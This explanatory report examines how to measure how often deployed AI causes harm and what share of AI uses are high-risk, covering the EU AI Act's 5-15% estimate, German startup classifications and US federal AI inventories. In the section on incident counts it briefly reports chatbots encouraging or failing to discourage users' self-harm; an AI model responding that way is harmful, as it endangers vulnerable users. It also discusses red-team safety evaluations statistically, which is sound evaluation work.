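# How often deployed AI does harm, and what share of its uses is low-risk

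## What a claim about low-risk AI has to measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems filter spam, recommend films, draft doctors' notes, rank job applicants and drive taxis. The harm a fault can do ranges from a few wasted minutes with a spam filter to a death with a taxi. Some lawmakers therefore sort uses of AI by risk and place most duties on the riskier ones. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It bans a few practices, sets strict duties for a "high-risk" class starting in December 2027, requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media, and adds no rules for the rest.

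This approach goes together with the belief that most uses of AI are harmless or nearly so. The European Commission, which proposed the Act, places the "vast majority" of AI systems now used in the EU in the class of minimal or no risk. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, says, "Most AI systems do not pose risks." Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a regulator, says in *Risk levels* that the vast majority of AI applications present no particular risks. Its examples include customer service chatbots, which the Commission puts one class higher, so the two "vast majorities" do not cover the same systems.

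A claim that most AI is low-risk can mean that most systems fall into a low-risk legal category, that most uses rarely end in harm, or that a small set of dangerous uses causes most of the total harm. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

The claim about legal class requires no data on harm. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains, so a tool that screens CVs is high-risk from the day it goes on sale. The Commission's estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications are high-risk is a share by legal class. The claims about frequency and total harm do require data on harm, and each requires different data. The Commission gives the example of facial recognition at train stations, where even a 0.1% error rate can matter because so many people pass the cameras. At that rate, harm is rare per scan, but a system that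 scans a million travellers misjudges a thousand of them.

Testing a claim about how often AI does harm requires a rate. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) defines the base rate of harm as the number of harms (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities for those harms to occur (the denominator), for one category of use over a stated period. Exposure is the amount of use that could have led to harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or loan applications scored. Santoro regards self-driving cars as the one field of AI where both numbers, crashes and miles driven, are readily available.

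### Harm, near miss and hazard

The numerator depends on what counts as a harm. The most widely shared definitions come from a paper by Perset and Aranda (2024) for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, including mental health; to the running of critical infrastructure; to human rights or other legally protected rights; or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, where harm could have followed but did not. Collections of news reports often use "incident" more loosely, for any recorded event in which an AI system allegedly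 caused harm or came close to it.

The OECD definition of an incident covers some harms that can't sensibly be counted per use. For example, training a model on proprietary material can infringe copyright, and so count as an incident, before anyone has used the model.

A trial of medical software shows how much the answer can depend on whether a study measures hazard or harm. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians in California who used a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note. The physicians checked 356 drafts and graded each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They found invented content in 11.5% of the drafts and omissions in 18%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error in the top two grades of severity, such as a wrong drug dose or a false statement that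 the patient had diabetes.

All of these errors are hazards in the OECD's sense. A wrong dose is a near miss if the physician catches it and an incident if the patient takes it and falls ill. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients to see which happened, so their figures don't measure how often the errors caused harm. The error rate also depends on how serious an error must be to count, so a vendor could truthfully say that about 95% of drafts had no serious error, while a critic could just as truthfully say that about a third had something wrong with them.

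Even when an injury is confirmed, AI may not have caused it. A patient who does badly after an AI-assisted decision might have done badly anyway, and Santoro notes that only a controlled comparison with unassisted care can show whether the AI made the difference. A full account would also subtract the harm that AI prevents by replacing something worse. For example, a self-driving car that sometimes crashes still reduces harm if the drivers it replaces crash more often.

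### The choice of denominator

Santoro's main example is health care, where he finds three plausible denominators. The finest is the model output, which includes every risk score, prediction or flag that a system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and current hospital records rarely allow anyone to trace an injury to a particular one. A coarser unit is the AI-assisted decision, where the system recommends something and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count such decisions if their electronic records flagged them, but most records do not. The coarsest is the patient encounter in which any AI was active. Hospitals can approximate that number from data they already hold, but it gives a trivial background use the same weight as one that drove the diagnosis.

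A base rate of harm is close to meaningless without its unit of counting. Suppose a hospital traces ten injuries in a year to its AI tools, and in that year it had 10,000 encounters with AI, 40,000 AI-assisted decisions and 2 million model outputs. The base rate is 1 in 1,000 encounters, 1 in 4,000 decisions or 1 in 200,000 outputs. All three rates are correct, but anyone who wants the tools to look safe will prefer to count outputs.

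Shares depend on the unit counted as much as rates do. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That is a share of companies, and the number of individual hiring decisions that AI shapes is unknown, because employers need not disclose it and vendors do not report it.

Laboratory tests have the same difficulty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic about its Claude 2 model. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the disclosure omits how many of those were worse than a standard refusal. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the relevant rate for use because users receive individual responses.

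When researchers have no count of use, they rely on proxies. For deepfake software, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) measures exposure using the "stars" that programmers give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars may track interest in a tool, but they are a poor measure of how many fake videos are made and a worse one of how many people those videos could hurt.

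An average can also hide who bears the harm. If a tenth of users face a 1 in 1,000 chance and the rest face none, the overall rate is only 1 in 10,000. For this reason, Santoro wants health-care denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway.

### Why incident counts rise

Most public evidence about AI harm consists of numerators alone. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes together at least three things. If each entry stands for one real harm, the relation is a simple product:

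recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × chance that a harm enters the record

The last factor, the inclusion probability, varies with the kind of harm, since a fatal crash makes the news and a wrongly rejected job application usually does not. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the events in the monitor's news-based collection are probably only a subset of those that occur.

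A doubling of recorded incidents could therefore come from twice the use, twice the danger per use, or twice the press attention. It could also come from four times the use at half the danger per use, in which case total harm would have doubled even though each use had become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues studied how many conversations involved chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when users in the United States sought support. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. Using surveys, web traffic and company figures, they then estimated that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a bad response from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share of relevant conversations with a bad response fell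 from 60% to about a third, while the number of database entries rose sixfold.

The estimates are rough because they extend one company's figures to all chatbots and count bad responses, whether or not the user came to harm. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell, and 32% to no clear classification. Still, the case shows why incident counts alone cannot establish whether the low-risk share is high or low. Few incidents in a category may mean that the systems are safe, that hardly anyone uses them, or that nobody records the harms.

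### Weighing harms by size

A base rate counts every harm equally, but risk, in the usual sense and in the AI Act's definition, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss.

| | Everyday uses | High-stakes uses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 950 | 50 |
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
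| Loss when harm occurs | €1,000 | €100,000 |
| Expected number of harms | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss | €95 | €5,000 |
| Share of all uses | 95% | 5% |
| Share of expected harms | 66% | 34% |
| Share of expected loss | 2% | 98% |

On these numbers, 95% of uses are low-risk, but the other 5% carry about 98% of the expected loss. Two thirds of all harmful events still happen in the everyday class, because it contains so many uses. A critic who counts events and a company that counts uses could therefore disagree about this table without either being wrong.

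Counting systems instead of uses would give another result. If one email assistant accounts for all 950 everyday uses, and four banks' credit-scoring tools account for the other 50, then four of the five systems are high-stakes.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits the expected loss further, into the product of three terms: the chance that a system fails, the chance that a failure turns into harm, and the average severity of the harm. The second term depends on how much the system does without a human check, so the same model can be low-risk as an adviser and high-risk as an automatic decision-maker. In the California trial of the drafting tool, for example, physicians measured how often the drafts went wrong, but the danger to patients depends on how often a wrong draft gets past the physician. The formula assumes that harm requires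 a failure, so it doesn't cover harm from a deepfake generator that works as its user intends.

Severity also makes the result sensitive to a small probability in the high-stakes class, which has the fewest uses from which to estimate it. If the chance of harm in that class were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected loss would drop from €5,000 to €50, and it would account for about a third of the total instead of nearly all of it.

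### What a clean record proves

The evidence for a low rate of harm is often that nothing has gone wrong yet. By the standard statistical "rule of three", if no harm occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 3/n.

If each use has a chance p of causing harm, the chance that n uses are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate, n harmless uses would be less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, p is about 3/n when n is above about 30.

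The rule became familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such series.

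Showing that a use of AI causes harm less than once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 uses without harm. The 50 high-stakes uses in the invented example were all harmless, but they show only that the rate of harm is below about 6%. To show that their expected loss per use is as low as the everyday class's 10 cents, we would need 3 million harmless uses, enough to establish a rate below 1 in a million.

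Kaur applies the same reasoning to safety tests. If a test finds no harm in 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 174. A test of that size would find no harm about 95% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, so passing it is weak evidence that the rate is any lower than that. Small tests do work for common harms, because 299 prompts with no harm are enough to make a rate of 1 in 100 implausible.

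The 30,000 is a minimum because real uses are seldom independent. Thirty thousand conversations from a few thousand people, or on a few hundred topics, contain less information than 30,000 independent ones. If the uses fall into groups of ten similar ones, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction that Kaur describes divides the sample size by 1.9, leaving the equivalent of about 16,000 independent uses.

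Undetected harm can weaken the result much more. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If only one harm in ten is noticed, 30,000 uses without a reported harm support a bound of about 1 in 1,000, ten times higher than the rule gives when every harm is noticed. Test results also apply to everyday use only if the test resembles everyday use. Kaur compared two public test sets with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is unsurprising for prompts written to provoke misbehaviour, but it means that passing such a test does not establish an upper limit on the rate of harm in ordinary use without a further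 argument connecting the two.

For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, 30,000 conversations is a small number, but it is hard to establish that all of them were harmless, because the harm may come days after the conversation ends. The company that runs the system is usually best placed to try. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, observe that developers and operators often hold the fullest records of exposure and failure, but may also have an interest in the result. They do not reject company analyses for that reason, since outsiders often cannot construct the denominator at all. They want companies to publish their definitions and assumptions, and independent researchers to repeat the work where feasible.

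## The European estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications are high-risk

The most familiar estimate of the share of AI applications that are high-risk is 5 to 15%. It comes from a cost calculation in the impact assessment that the European Commission published with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 (p. 69). The Commission reasoned, without counting applications, that the high-risk class would cover exceptional circumstances and should therefore include no more than 5 to 15% of applications.

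The Commission needed a share to estimate what the law would cost. It expected EU investment in AI to be as high as €65 billion by 2025 and compliance to add 4 to 5% to the cost of a system. Compliance would therefore cost about €3 billion if the rules covered every application, and €100 million to €500 million if they covered 5 to 15%. In the same passage, the Commission acknowledged that it could not estimate the costs precisely because lawmakers had not yet decided which uses would count as high-risk, so the 5 to 15% was also a guess.

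To choose which uses to list as high-risk, the Commission started with 132 real use cases from a draft report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and screened them for risk. It did not present the 5 to 15% estimate as a result of that screening.

A year later, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, challenged the number in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. Voss pointed to the study behind the Commission's cost estimates, whose researchers had assumed that high-risk systems made up 10% of investment in AI and had added that "the actual proportion is unknown". Their figure also measures investment rather than applications. If high-risk systems cost about twice as much to build as the rest, 5% of applications would take about 10% of the investment. Voss's alternative figure of up to 35% is the share of the European economy in sectors with uses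 on the high-risk list, but most sectors contain both high-risk and low-risk systems. The Commission gave the example of document management in the justice system, a low-risk use in a high-risk sector.

*The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), an article from the US think tank ITIF, quotes the analyst Ben Mueller, who had published a rival cost estimate, as saying that the debate over the Act's cost depended on the share of systems that would count as high-risk. The researchers on the supporting study expected companies to react to the law. A company may drop a product or describe its purpose differently to stay out of the high-risk class, and the share would then fall without any system becoming safer.

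The final Act has four tiers. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety check under existing EU law, or if it serves a purpose on a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Article 50 sets a third tier of transparency duties, which require chatbots to make clear that they are machines and synthetic content to carry a mark. Everything else is minimal-risk, and the Act only encourages voluntary codes for it. The tiers overlap, since a chatbot that interviews job applicants can have both high-risk and transparency duties. *Qualifying and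 Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) therefore uses only three levels of risk and leaves out the transparency tier.

### Early counts under the draft law

The first attempts to count high-risk systems came from Germany, while the law was still a draft. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, an initiative that promotes AI in European industry, assessed 106 systems from a public library of business uses. It judged 19 high-risk (18%), 44 low-risk (42%) and one possibly prohibited, and could not classify the other 42 (40%).

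appliedAI estimated that the high-risk share would be 18% if none of the unclear cases were high-risk and 58% if all of them were. After talks with the European institutions, it thought most of the unclear cases could end up in the lower-risk class. Much of the uncertainty came from undefined terms. For example, the high-risk class includes "safety components", but software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance often sits outside the machine, and appliedAI could not tell whether it counted as a component. It also could not tell whether a bank that is legally required to look for money laundering is acting on behalf of the police.

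Even the 18% depends heavily on which systems appliedAI put in its library. The library holds roughly ten systems from each of ten business functions, regardless of how many AI systems each function has in practice. Nine of the 19 high-risk systems are in human resources, and none of the 14 marketing and sales systems is high-risk. Without human resources, the high-risk share of the remaining 96 systems would be about 10%, in the middle of the Commission's range. The sample is also small. Even if it had been random, 19 out of 106 would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 26%.

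In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues used a larger list of AI products and projects, collected by the German platform Lernende Systeme. They found that the 2021 draft would regulate about 30% of them and leave the rest as low-risk, but warned that the list was not representative.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combines the 106 business systems with 535 from Hauer and colleagues, for a total of 641. Almost three in ten are high-risk and about one in ten are unclear. The database adds little independent evidence, since five sixths of its entries come from the list that had already given about 30%. It also shows where the high-risk cases come from, with 147 systems relating to product-safety law and 75 to the list of sensitive uses. The institute cautions that the many medical devices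 among them may be a peculiarity of the sample.

### The count of 628 startups

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) is the largest count under the final law. It covers 628 German startups and 2,451 use cases, the separate purposes for which the startups offer their AI. The institute is a non-profit subsidiary of appliedAI, and the Bavarian government funded the work.

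The startups come from the institute's directory. Companies can apply to join or be nominated by the institute's partners, which are mainly venture capital firms and technology companies. A company must have its headquarters in Germany, have started up or switched its core business to AI less than ten years ago, and have AI at its core or make significant use of it. The institute says it removed 69 of the directory's 687 companies because they had closed, moved or been sold. That would leave 618, not 628, and the study does not explain the difference.

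A language model with web search first read each startup's website and described its use cases, including the intended purpose, the sector, the data and the effect on individuals. Five language models from different companies then each assigned every use case to a class and gave reasons, and the majority choice became the label. Finally, two human reviewers checked the label. If either rejected it, the two discussed the case and chose the class they found most reasonable. The institute says its experts reviewed every classification. It also says there were "600-plus use cases", which would be about one per startup.

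The institute then classified each startup by its riskiest use case. The reviewers could not classify 69 startups. Of the remaining 559, 142 were high-risk (25.4%), 147 had transparency duties but no high-risk use (26.3%) and 270 were low-risk (48.3%). None offered a prohibited system. High-risk startups were most common in health (where many make medical devices), in transport, and among companies that sell tools such as recruitment software to every industry. Among the 111 startups that build on generative AI, 14 were high-risk and 66 had transparency duties.

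Human reviewers lowered the high-risk share by about ten percentage points. The models alone had classified 197 of the 559 startups (35.2%) as high-risk. The reviewers moved 49 of those to low-risk and six to the transparency tier, and they moved no startups into the high-risk class.

The institute reports that its tool was 89.6% accurate, but this is the share of startups for which the reviewers kept the models' label. The reviewers saw that label before deciding, and a plausible label with written reasons is easy to accept. Two lawyers who classified the startups without seeing the labels might have agreed with the models less often. The institute does not report how often its two reviewers disagreed with each other. It says it decided against stronger methods because it wanted an exploratory map, which is reasonable, but a ten-point correction by two people makes the 25.4% less certain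 than the decimal place makes it look.

Leaving out the 69 unplaced startups, as the institute does, in effect assumes that they have the same mix of classes as the rest. The high-risk share would be 22.6% (142 of 628) if none of them were high-risk and 33.6% (211 of 628) if all of them were. The upper bound is probably too high, because some of the open questions have nothing to do with the high-risk class. For example, the reviewers could not tell whether one news-monitoring tool wrote new text, which would bring transparency duties, or only found existing articles. For a battery-monitoring platform, by contrast, the open question was whether it performed a safety function, which could make it high-risk.

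The institute also probably counted some systems as high-risk that the law would exempt. It ignored the exemption in Article 6(3) for listed systems that pose no significant risk, because the Commission had not yet published its draft guidelines. Descriptions written to attract customers may leave out details that determine a system's risk class. The sample excludes large companies, public bodies and most older software firms, which may use AI for different purposes. The count covers what startups sell, so it cannot show the mix of AI in use across the economy.

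### From startups to use cases

The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate "does not apply to German AI startups", but the institute counted companies, while the Commission estimated a share of applications. A startup that offers a document summariser, a translation tool, a sales forecast and a diagnostic system counts as one high-risk company, even if only the diagnostic system is high-risk.

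The startups average about 3.9 use cases each. The study doesn't break down the 2,451 use cases by risk class, so the same share of high-risk startups could correspond to very different shares of high-risk use cases. For simplicity, the table assumes that every startup has the average number.

| Assumption | High-risk share of use cases | Low-risk share of use cases |
|---|---|---|
| Each regulated startup has one regulated use case, and its others are low-risk | 6.5% | 87% |
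| The classes of a startup's use cases are independent of one another | 7% | 83% |
| All of a startup's use cases are in the same class | 25% | 48% |

The first row is 25.4% divided by 3.9. The second assumes each use case has a chance p of being high-risk, so a startup has no high-risk use case with probability (1 − p)^3.9. Since 74.6% of the startups had none, p is about 7%.

By the same formula, 18% of startups would have at least one high-risk use case if 5% of use cases were high-risk and independent of one another, and 47% would if 15% were. The institute's figure of 25.4% lies between the two, so it is roughly consistent with the Commission's estimate if use cases are independent.

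A startup's use cases are unlikely to be fully independent. A company that sells software for screening CVs may also sell software for evaluating staff, and both purposes are on the high-risk list. Such clustering pushes the true share above 7%. But the share would exceed the Commission's upper limit of 15% only if high-risk startups had, on average, more than 2.3 high-risk use cases out of 3.9. That could be true of specialists in recruitment or medical imaging, but it is less likely for companies with a varied range of products. The institute had its models classify every use case individually, so it could settle the question by publishing the average number of high-risk use cases per high-risk startup.

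Until then, the study neither confirms nor overturns the 5 to 15% estimate. It does show that far more than 15% of the startups in this directory will probably have to deal with the high-risk rules for at least one product, unless the exemption releases many of them. The share of companies may be more useful than the share of applications to a regulator planning how many companies to supervise, or to an investor estimating the cost of compliance. The institute uses the share of companies to argue for more support for startups and for a delay to the high-risk duties.

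The startup figures also neither confirm nor refute the Commission's statement that the "vast majority" of AI systems are minimal-risk. Only 48.3% of the startups were low-risk, but a startup counted as low-risk only if all its use cases were. The share of use cases that were low-risk could be as low as 48%, which is less than a majority, or as high as 87%, which most people would call a vast majority.

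### How well people and models agree on a class

All of these counts depend on a competent person being able to tell which class a system belongs to. The evidence on this is limited and not very encouraging. In *Tough Decisions?* (2023), Hanif, Constantino and colleagues asked 16 people, seven of them with legal training, to sort eight short descriptions of systems into the draft Act's four tiers. Each person classified four systems unaided and then four using a decision tree. Half of the descriptions were easy cases that the draft mentions, such as a spam filter and a chatbot.

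The participants classified 65.6% of the easy cases correctly without help and 71.9% with the decision tree, an improvement of two answers out of 32. Those with legal training did somewhat better, at 71.4% without the tree and 78.6% with it.

Hanif and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.67 before they rely on a classification. Unaided, participants reached 0.32 on the easy cases and 0.23 on the hard ones, which included software that transcribes speech and a social robot for children with autism. The decision tree raised agreement on the easy cases to 0.44 but lowered it on the hard ones to 0.09. The experiment was small. Participants also spent only about a minute and a half on each case, so a company's lawyers with a full technical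 file should do better. But the institute's reviewers also had only short descriptions to work from.

People who know the system in question find it difficult to classify too. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web tool that follows the final text of the Act and tested it with 78 employees of a large industrial company. In the first round, 11 people classified a system from their own work while the researchers watched, and half of those who answered a later survey had felt confident using the tool on their own. In the second round, 21 of 67 people reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether EU product law requires an outside check. The answer decides one of the two routes into the high-risk class and can depend on any of 20 other laws. Schnitzer and colleagues did not test whether people's answers were correct,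 so their survey can show only how confident people felt.

Language models can classify thousands of systems cheaply, but they seem to rate risk too high. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a model's classes for 138 imagined uses of AI in phones and wearable devices matched those of two researchers 85% of the time. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model system on 339 invented scenarios. The system did well on prohibited and high-risk scenarios but recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk ones. A language model wrote each scenario to fit a given class, so the test may not resemble real products. But the models in the startup study also rated risk too high, and reviewers removed 55 startups that the models had put in the high-risk class. A purely automated count would probably understate the low-risk share.

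When few systems are high-risk, even a modest error rate can distort the measured share. Suppose that 10 of every 100 systems are high-risk and that a classifier labels 90% of each class correctly. It will correctly label nine systems as high-risk and wrongly add nine of the other 90. The measured share is then 18%, almost double the true one. Most error rates in the studies above are higher than the 10% assumed here, which is already enough to move an estimate from inside the Commission's range to outside it.

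### A class assigned before any harm

Even if every application were classified correctly and counted in the right unit, the estimate would still be a share of purposes. The European legislators sorted uses into tiers by the risk they anticipated, an assessment Gasiola and colleagues describe as abstract. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating that risk, from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The Act's definition of risk does not specify how to measure the probability and severity of harm, or how to combine them.

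A provider that must assess its own system can therefore choose a unit that makes the risk look smaller, such as the chance of harm per interaction instead of per year. It can also collect little data and, if it records no harm, treat the probability of harm as zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and recommend that regulators ask for estimates under several definitions.

In their reading, the legislators considered severity first and probability second, if at all. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has some exceptions, does not depend on how often the technology misidentifies people. Putting severity first is a defensible way to protect fundamental rights, because a grave interference may be unacceptable even if rare. But it makes a system's tier a poor guide to how often that system does harm.

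In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission described robust and representative evidence of harm from AI as scarce, for lack of data and ways to monitor harm. It could hardly have based the tiers on observed harm, so lawmakers predicted the risk from a system's purpose. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore stay in the transparency tier even after it has encouraged some users to harm themselves.

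## The United States government's inventory of its own AI uses

The US federal government publishes lists of the AI its own agencies use or plan to use, whereas the German counts cover what startups offer for sale. President Trump ordered the first inventories in 2020, and Congress required them by law in 2022. Agencies report every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. The inventories count "use cases", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as specific scenarios in which AI serves an agency's mission, improves its decisions or benefits the public.

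The inventory is closer to a census than the German samples, because agencies must list every use that isn't exempt. But the exemptions are large. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit an inventory, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless it aims to build a tool for the agency or already influences decisions about individuals. Agencies can withhold other entries from the public version on legal grounds, such as the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, but not to avoid embarrassment. The public lists therefore omit military targeting and intelligence work, where mistakes could be among the most serious.

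The inventory also includes many systems that nobody relies on, because agencies must list uses they are still developing or testing and those they have dropped since the last inventory. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status in the 2025 inventory were still in development or in a pilot. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 9% of all entries had been retired. A tool still in development has had almost no chance to harm the public, so it doesn't belong in the denominator of a harm rate.

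### From two risk categories to one

Under President Biden, OMB required extra safeguards for two kinds of AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes "safety-impacting" AI as having significant effects on human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, and "rights-impacting" AI as having significant effects on civil rights, privacy or access to services. Agencies had additional duties for rights-impacting uses under OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, such as testing whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups and notifying people when its use led to a decision against them.

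In April 2025, Russell Vought, OMB's director under President Trump, merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI. His memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), defines AI as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, access to services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. It lists 15 groups of purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding on benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption for a use by explaining in writing why that use does not meet the definition. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to test, assess and monitor their high-impact uses as the memorandum requires, or end those uses.

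The earlier test appears broader because it covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. A program that ranks leads for an investigator can influence an investigation without being a principal basis for any decision. Friedler, who contributed to the Biden memorandum, told FedScoop that whether an output is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell", since such systems usually inform a person who then decides. Friedler and Selbst had nevertheless judged the coverage of the two memoranda largely consistent, although Vought's list of presumed purposes drops election systems and several uses in education.

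### The share marked high-impact

The 2024 totals come from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), and the 2025 totals come from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The count of high-impact uses at NASA comes from FedScoop.

| | 2024 (rights- or safety-impacting) | 2025 (high-impact) |
|---|---|---|
| All reported uses | 2,133 | 3,611 |
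| Uses in the riskier class | 351 | 445 |
| Share in the riskier class | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |
| NASA | 0 of 18 | 1 of 425 |
| All agencies except Veterans Affairs | 206 of 1,904 (11%) | 230 of 3,244 (7%) |

The 12.3% figure falls within the European Commission's range of 5 to 15% but doesn't support that estimate, because the American definition is different and a government that runs hospitals and prisons has different uses for AI than the economy as a whole.

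The share of uses in the riskier class varied greatly between agencies. In 2024, Veterans Affairs and the Department of Justice together had 77% of the uses in that class, and 25 of the 41 agencies had none. The Department of Health and Human Services placed only four of its 271 uses in it. Differences in their work probably explain part of the contrast between Veterans Affairs, which treats patients in its own hospitals, and Health and Human Services, which mostly funds, regulates and studies health care. But the two departments may also have read the definition differently.

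### Why the share fell

Between the two inventories, the share of uses in the riskier class fell by four percentage points, while their number rose by 94. Much of the fall comes from NASA, whose reported uses rose from 18 to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI but had started to include research and development projects it used to leave out. If NASA had listed 18 uses again, the government-wide share would have been 13.9%.

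The new definition probably accounts for some of the rest. In 2025, agencies classified 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not", often because the output was not a principal basis for a decision.

| 2025 inventory | High-impact share |
|---|---|
| As published | 12.3% |
| If NASA had listed only 18 uses | 13.9% |
| If agencies had kept the 110 presumed uses as high-impact | 15.4% |
| Both of these changes | 17.3% |
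| If 41 agencies had each added 20 office tools | 10.0% |

With both changes, the share is slightly higher than in 2024, so the fall could have happened without any change in risk. This doesn't prove that the riskier share held steady, because some of the 110 uses might have fallen outside the old definition too.

Comparing the same uses in both years suggests a smaller effect. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of those in the riskier class in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 left, including a machine-learning tool for triaging threats at FBI field offices. Eight others moved into it. The net loss of 24 uses lowers the 2025 share by only about 0.7 percentage points. But the comparison can't cover uses that were new in 2025, and agencies may have applied the narrower test to many of those.

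How agencies count office software could change the share further. OMB lets them report 20 common kinds of tool collectively, such as those that transcribe meetings, sort email or draft documents, unless a particular use is high-impact. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, has separate files for individual and consolidated uses. If each of the 41 agencies that Brookings counted had instead added one entry for each of the 20 kinds, the total would have grown by 820 and the share would have dropped to 10%. Some agencies also list the statistical programs R and Stata as AI uses, occasionally more than once, while others don't list them.

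### Agencies that classify themselves

Each agency decides for itself which of its uses are high-impact, and even offices within one agency have disagreed. Brookings found two Department of Justice entries for what appears to be the same use of PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend and that has helped determine eligibility for early release. One office had marked it high-impact and the other had not. At the Department of Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency removed uses from the high-impact class when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. The border agency kept such uses in the class but noted that the output was not the sole basis.

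Agencies also have a reason to avoid the high-impact label, because it brings work. Around the April 2026 deadline, the Department of Energy removed the label from two uses at a national laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. These changes may well be right, since an office assistant does not seem high-impact. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a less clearly justified change. The border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had previously published about the tool's safeguards.

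Some agencies don't publish risk levels for their AI uses. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, left risk levels out of its inventory. Dividing the number of high-impact uses by the total therefore counts the unrated uses as lower-risk.

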